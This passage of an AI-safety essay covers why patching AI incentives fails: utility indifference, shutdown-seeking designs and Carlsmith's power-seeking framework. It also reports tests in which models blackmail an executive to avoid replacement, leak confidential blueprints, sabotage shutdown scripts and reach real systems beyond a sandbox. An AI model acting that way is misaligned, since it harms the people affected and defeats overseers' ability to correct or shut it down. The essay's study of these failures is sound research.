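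Soares thinks programmers may train an AI to avoid a plan under one description, but the AI may later arrive at the same advantage by a way of thinking that the training didn't cover. His human example is Paul Tibbets, who piloted the plane that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Tibbets's mother had probably taught him not to hurt people, and few people could bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others directly, but he still dropped the bomb.

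Soares admits that he offers little defence of this step from truths to advantages, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Good reasoners can't easily avoid believing what the evidence shows, but they can know about an advantage and decline to use it, as Thorstad does with the bank he could rob. The argument is strongest against an agent whose restraint depends on recognising particular kinds of plan, and weaker against one that objects to deceiving people however it describes the plan to itself.

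### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, has proposed making better use of patches. He imagines a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and after another patch a red one. The robot could treat the patches as examples rather than separate rules, and infer that it shouldn't break any vases. Armstrong hopes that an AI given sufficiently varied patches could infer quite different restrictions that nobody had written down, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

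He leaves open whether any set of examples could support such inferences, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate the people who provide the examples. Arbital is pessimistic, because human values vary in too many ways for a hand-labelled set of examples to cover. Even if the robot in the vase story learns never to break a vase, it still gains by rushing, so it may knock over a lamp next. The inferred rule is a broader patch, and it removes the pressure only if the robot comes to care about what the rule protects.

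### Permitting only approved strategies

Another remedy is to allow only plans that resemble ones people have approved, rather than every plan except those on a list. In the table of plans, the agent could use only D and plans much like it. E would then be excluded even if nobody had foreseen it.

This requires a definition of "much like it". Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a conservative concept as a simple rule that admits as few cases as possible. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and 4, 14 and 28 are not. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but it also admits −1 and enormous numbers unlike any of the examples. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and admits much less. A list of just the four examples is the safest rule, but it isn't simple and admits nothing new.

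The practical test is to have an AI make a burrito that is safe to eat after being shown five burritos and five other objects. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, the programmers have to think of every poison and include an example of each. If it learns a conservative rule, five burritos that happen not to be poisonous may be enough. The AI would also plan conservatively, buying ingredients and cooking them instead of building a burrito with nanomachines, and it could check any unusual step with a person.

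The pressure toward the excluded plans remains, because E would still be worth 995 to the agent and only the definition of "conservative" now rules it out. Arbital warns that a powerful search may find a dangerous plan that technically fits the definition, and that asking users to check unusual steps also has problems. The approach has an advantage over a list of bans because it forbids new kinds of plan until someone approves them. But a narrow definition also excludes useful plans, and each time the designers relax it they may let in a harmful one.

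### Removing the pressure at its source

Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer an AI that has no incentive to resist. Arbital's list of the pressures that most need removing includes pressures on an AI to avoid shutdown, to improve itself as fast as possible, to convince the programmers that it is aligned whether or not it is, to get around safety precautions that limit it, and to model humans in as much detail as possible. The hope is that a solution for shutdown would generalise to the others.

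Soares and colleagues examine utility indifference in most detail, a method they adapted from a proposal by Armstrong. It combines a normal utility function, N, with a shutdown function, S, that rewards the AI for shutting down properly. The simple way to combine them is to use N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose the AI expects 100 from normal operation and 60 from being shut down. If it were sure somebody was going to press the button, it would gain 40 by preventing that. If shutdown were worth 150 instead, it would gain 50 by getting somebody to press the button, and might do so by deliberately behaving alarmingly.

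Utility indifference adds a correction to S that makes the two cases equal:

correction = expected N if nobody presses − expected S if somebody presses

In the example, the correction is 100 − 60 = 40, so the AI expects 100 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI wouldn't give up any utility under N just to change the probability of a press. If someone does press the button, the AI shuts down. The correction reduces the pressure to block the button to zero, whereas a penalty would only outweigh it.

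However, the correction has side effects. Suppose the AI is writing software for heavy machinery and could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. If they don't stop, the shutdown goes badly and S falls, but the correction rises by the same amount. The AI therefore won't accept even a tiny inconvenience to make them stop.

In a second example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI under N if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the AI only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of N if nobody presses would be 10, and the correction would give the AI the same 10 after a press. The arm raises the AI's expected utility from 5 to 10 without affecting the coin. The correction therefore creates a pressure of 5, by the numerical definition,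 toward the AI pressing its own button.

An attempt to remove a pressure at its source can therefore also have flaws that resist patching. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might solve the coin problem, but found the machinery problem harder because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Arbital describes several other versions, which either have known flaws or remain uncertain. In one, the AI treats the probability of a press as fixed at 25 percent. It would act as though buying a lottery ticket and committing to press the button if the ticket lost would give it a 75 percent chance of winning.

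Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes making shutdown the AI's own goal. An AI that gained access to its off-button would press it, and one that learned how to escape human control would shut down instead of harming people. The main worry, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that an AI that can't reach the button has a reason to manipulate people into pressing it. Goldstein argues this problem is less serious than it seems. The design leaves instrumental pressure in place but directs it toward shutdown, so its safety depends on whether the AI's easiest route to being switched off is harmless.

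## The case that the pressure can be avoided or outweighed

### Building a different kind of agent

Most of the remedies so far start with an agent that maximises something and try to make it safe, but Paul Christiano thinks developers should start elsewhere. In a comment on Arbital's page about the nearest unblocked strategy, he accepts nearly all of the argument but takes it as a case against the approach of giving an AI an explicit goal and subtracting ad hoc penalties. He argues that people can't write down everything they value, and that adding a penalty only gives them another rough substitute for what they want. An AI that serves their values therefore can't be one that maximises something they have written down.

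Christiano therefore tends to say that he doesn't expect such problems to arise, whereas Yudkowsky would call them serious. Christiano thinks any design with this flaw would also fail for many other reasons, and that reasonable people will mostly explore designs that could work or that fail in subtler ways. He wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about anything except what other people would do.

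Yudkowsky replies by proposing a sharper point of disagreement, which is whether advanced agents will be consequentialists or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thinks they will, and expects Christiano to answer with approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. He bets that these will turn out to maximise too once someone works out the design in more detail. He doesn't explain how, but one possibility is an AI that searches a huge set of actions for the one with the highest predicted rating. It may find an action that earns its rating by misleading the overseer, and if the designers forbid that trick, the next-best action may be a similar one.

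Christiano was largely right about what developers would build. Nobody gives today's language models a utility function with a list of penalty terms. But businesses that use these models write goals and prohibitions into the models' instructions, and those prohibitions are still patches.

### When an incentive is strong enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, grants that an AI with long-term goals may have some incentive to seek power. Like Thorstad, he denies that this settles what it will do. He compares the AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best way of gaining power that people didn't intend it to have, with the best option that isn't rogue. Four quantities decide between them:

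- Ambition is how much the AI values the power it would gain.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain that power.
- Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.
- Satisfaction is how good it finds the best option that isn't rogue.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false identity. To put invented numbers on her motives, suppose she values the money at 100, dislikes the lying and stealing by 40, dislikes failure by 80, and values carrying on with her job at 20. The theft is worth

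0.5 × (100 − 40) − 0.5 × 80 = −10

so she keeps her job. The pressure toward the theft is 0.5 × 100 = 50, and her other motives outweigh it. The next table changes her circumstances but not how much she wants the money.

| Her situation | Value of the theft | Value of her job |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of success, usual inhibition | −10 | 20 |
| Even chance, but a method she doesn't object to | 10 | 20 |
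| 99% chance, usual inhibition | 58.6 | 20 |
| 99% chance and a method she doesn't object to | 98.2 | 20 |

An AI with very many routes to power is likely to have one that it doesn't object to. If it is also almost certain to succeed, failure aversion hardly matters either. Ambition then only has to exceed satisfaction, so a weak incentive is enough. If the employee were certain to succeed and didn't object to the method, she would steal even if she valued the money at 21.

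Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk implicitly assume this situation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a complicated mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and so will always have a use for more matter and energy. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI one reason to take over, but that it will try only if its other motives don't outweigh that reason. He argues that we can safely assume they won't only when takeover has almost no downside for the AI.

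He considers it disturbingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could be in that position, especially if AI abilities rise very fast. But other AI systems would exist by then, and people could use them to strengthen computer security and watch for misbehaviour. He compares this with how societies prevent crime, both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He acknowledges that this could fail, because the AI systems acting as a check might join the one they are meant to check, or stop taking instructions for reasons of their own.

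### Motives that judge actions

Much of Carlsmith's hope rests on inhibition, and in particular on non-consequentialist motivations. An agent with a rule against lying will refuse to lie now even if that means it will tell five lies later. An agent that wanted to minimise its lies over time would tell the one lie, and because its goal concerns outcomes, it would also be under instrumental pressure to gain control over its own future.

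The same distinction applies to following instructions. An AI that wants to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime has a reason to avoid shutdown. An AI that only aims for its present action to follow its instructions will shut down when told to, even though it will never follow another instruction. Such an AI could still work towards distant outcomes. If someone told it to make money over ten years without breaking the law, it would obey both parts because both are instructions. But there would still be pressure to break the law, because some illegal plans would make more money.

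Some alignment writers doubt that a highly capable agent would keep such motives. Yudkowsky has argued that an agent that doesn't maximise a consistent utility function will choose strategies that are worse by its own standards, such as paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it began. Carlsmith answers that an agent with a rule against lying can rank its options consistently at any one moment. Its preferences change over time because it now cares about not lying now, and later will care about not lying then. Even if this puts the agent at a disadvantage, it matters how large the disadvantage is. He says that charisma and energy seem to contribute far more to people's success than immunity to unfavourable trades.

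He concedes that the nearest unblocked strategy problem is perhaps the most central concern about this approach. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take over without lying, or build a second AI that lies on its behalf, much as Clippy+ would build a calculator to get around its penalty on searching. If there are enough ways to take over, even an AI that followed human moral ideals perfectly might find one that those ideals allow.

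Giving a motive the right weight is also difficult. If it is too weak, the AI's ambitions will outweigh it. If a motive against lying is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with the tiny probability that any given action counts as a lie. Clippy+ has a mild version of this problem, since a one-in-a-thousand doubt about its penalty is enough to stop it acting. Carlsmith therefore favours finite weights. He is fairly hopeful about AI systems of intermediate ability, but thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange, smarter-than-human systems to turn down opportunities for power.

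### Habits shaped by training

Carlsmith's framework still describes an agent that weighs one option against another. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, doubts that AI models work so neatly. In the usual argument, as he describes it, a model trained on many different tasks learns that power helps with all of them, then applies this lesson to the world. He objects that this assumes a model with a single narrow goal, pursued "in a clean, consequentialist manner".

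According to Amodei, models learn a wide range of humanlike motives, or personas, from the human writing in their early training. Later training mostly selects among these personas. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone.

People who defended this view online illustrated it with two imaginary programming agents. One looks for the actions that would maximise the probability that the software gets written, and finds that taking over the world is among them. The other has learned habits that produce good code. It might follow the argument for taking over the world, find no mistake in it, and go on writing code, because its training never made it care about the probability that the software gets written. Human experts often work from habit too, although getting to the Moon required comparing plans by their results.

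Critics replied that the advantages of power are facts about the world, as Soares says of deception, and don't depend on how a particular AI thinks. A system that doesn't use them will be less capable than one that does. So even if one developer builds a capable AI that doesn't use these advantages, another can build a more powerful one that does, probably without much extra effort. This is a serious point about competition. Somebody may eventually build an AI that acts on the pressure, but that would tell us little about whether a particular model does so now.

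Amodei worries that habit-driven models could still be dangerous. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, take a moral idea to an extreme, or develop a power-hungry personality. It would then behave much like an agent under instrumental pressure, but for a different reason.

### What tests can show

The main question is whether capable AI systems compare outcomes widely enough for instrumental pressure to affect what they do. The comparison would have to include options that nobody trained them to use, since otherwise blocking the familiar ones might be enough. This is hard to test by watching what models do. A model might resist shutdown because staying on serves its goal, but also because its instructions were unclear, it took the situation for a story or a puzzle, or training had made the response habitual.

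In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an agent that handled email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the agent that day. In the main version, the agent's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, which the company was abandoning and the agent's replacement wouldn't share. Another version assigned no goal and described a replacement with the same priorities as the agent. A control version removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. For four of the models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which the model attempted blackmail.

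| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

Avoiding replacement serves a model's assigned goal only if the replacement wouldn't pursue that goal. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 fit this account of instrumental pressure well, because they rarely or never blackmailed anyone when they had no such goal to protect. Claude Opus 4 fits less well, because it usually resorted to blackmail even when its replacement had the same priorities and it had much less to gain. In their written reasoning, models in that version of the test sometimes distrusted the description of the replacement or simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

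A second scenario removed self-preservation as a motive by having the company guarantee that it wouldn't replace or restrict the agent. A message, supposedly from a rival firm that shared the agent's goal, then asked for confidential blueprints. All 16 models leaked them, at rates from 4 to 100 percent. Claude Opus 4 did so under each of eight assigned goals, some of them direct opposites, at rates from 2 to 84 percent. Although this resembles instrumental convergence, Anthropic designed each version so that the leak would serve the assigned goal. The result is therefore evidence that models act on useful strategies, but not that most goals make leaking useful.

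Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4 with instructions not to endanger people, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. In the versions with both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, blackmail fell from 96 to 37 percent and leaking from 96 to 75 percent. These figures don't show whether the model switched to a similar plan that the instructions didn't cover. Such plans were available, since in a run without these instructions Claude Sonnet 3.6 told the executive's wife about his affair, in a message disguised as an automated alert, instead of blackmailing him.

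The scenarios were also contrived. The researchers had closed off ethical alternatives, which models tended to choose when they were available, and had revised the prompts to make bad behaviour by two Claude models more likely. Details such as a secret affair and a deadline may have made that behaviour look like the expected next step in the story.

In another test, of 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 was told to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. This makes it less likely that the model was only playing along with a test. But models' written reasoning does not always reliably reflect what they are doing, and whatever led the model to write "real" may also have led it to blackmail.

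### The shutdown tests

Unclear instructions explain more of the behaviour in another well-known case. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partway through the problems, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The test counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately, without first saving its work or looking at the script. Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 runs.

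| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No clarified instruction, but shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

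The clearer instructions also stopped all resistance by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions were a simpler explanation than a survival drive. Gemini often treated the warning as part of a puzzle. In 89 percent of the runs in which it failed to comply despite being told to, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the real challenge.

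Palisade's clearer prompts reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and Google DeepMind found them less effective than its own prompts in its version of the test. Palisade also found that harder maths problems made almost no difference to resistance, but that moving the instructions from the user's message to the developer's increased it. It isn't obvious why unclear wording would make resistance increase when the instructions are moved.

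These results are evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, but they are consistent with instrumental pressure. The model resisted shutdown when it threatened the task and stopped resisting once the task was finished. In the comments on the post, a critic argued that the model had recognized that staying on would help, but gave priority to an explicit instruction. One of the researchers agreed that this narrow kind of instrumental reasoning could explain the results, but saw no evidence of a general tendency that would persist across tasks. The researcher also thought that the worst dangers become much easier to handle if developers can reliably make models prioritize such constraints.

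The clearer instruction may have outweighed the pressure, as the penalty does for Clippy+. Or it may have changed the model's goal so that finishing the problems no longer mattered, making the model more like the scrap maker. Either would give 100 percent compliance. The critic predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not work, and that developers would have to mention shutdown explicitly. The researcher agreed about this test, saying that the model often didn't know what the user intended.

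Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment often treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. He also notes that when models have resisted control, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or being helpful, rather than to pursue strange long-term goals.

### Results from 2026

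Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more recent cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A model that believed its instructions could have attacked a real system thinking it was simulated, so the incidents are only weak evidence that Claude would knowingly attack a real one. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

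In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. A configuration error can't explain this, because the institute had enabled internet access deliberately. Goal-driven pressure could explain it if outside systems seemed to offer a way to the data, but so could a habit learned from similar challenges or a misunderstanding about which systems were part of the test.

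Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that a newer version, Mythos 5.2, breaks out of its sandbox (the closed-off environment it is supposed to stay in) less than before. This improvement could come from a lasting change in the model's motives, from better behaviour when it suspects a test, or from both.
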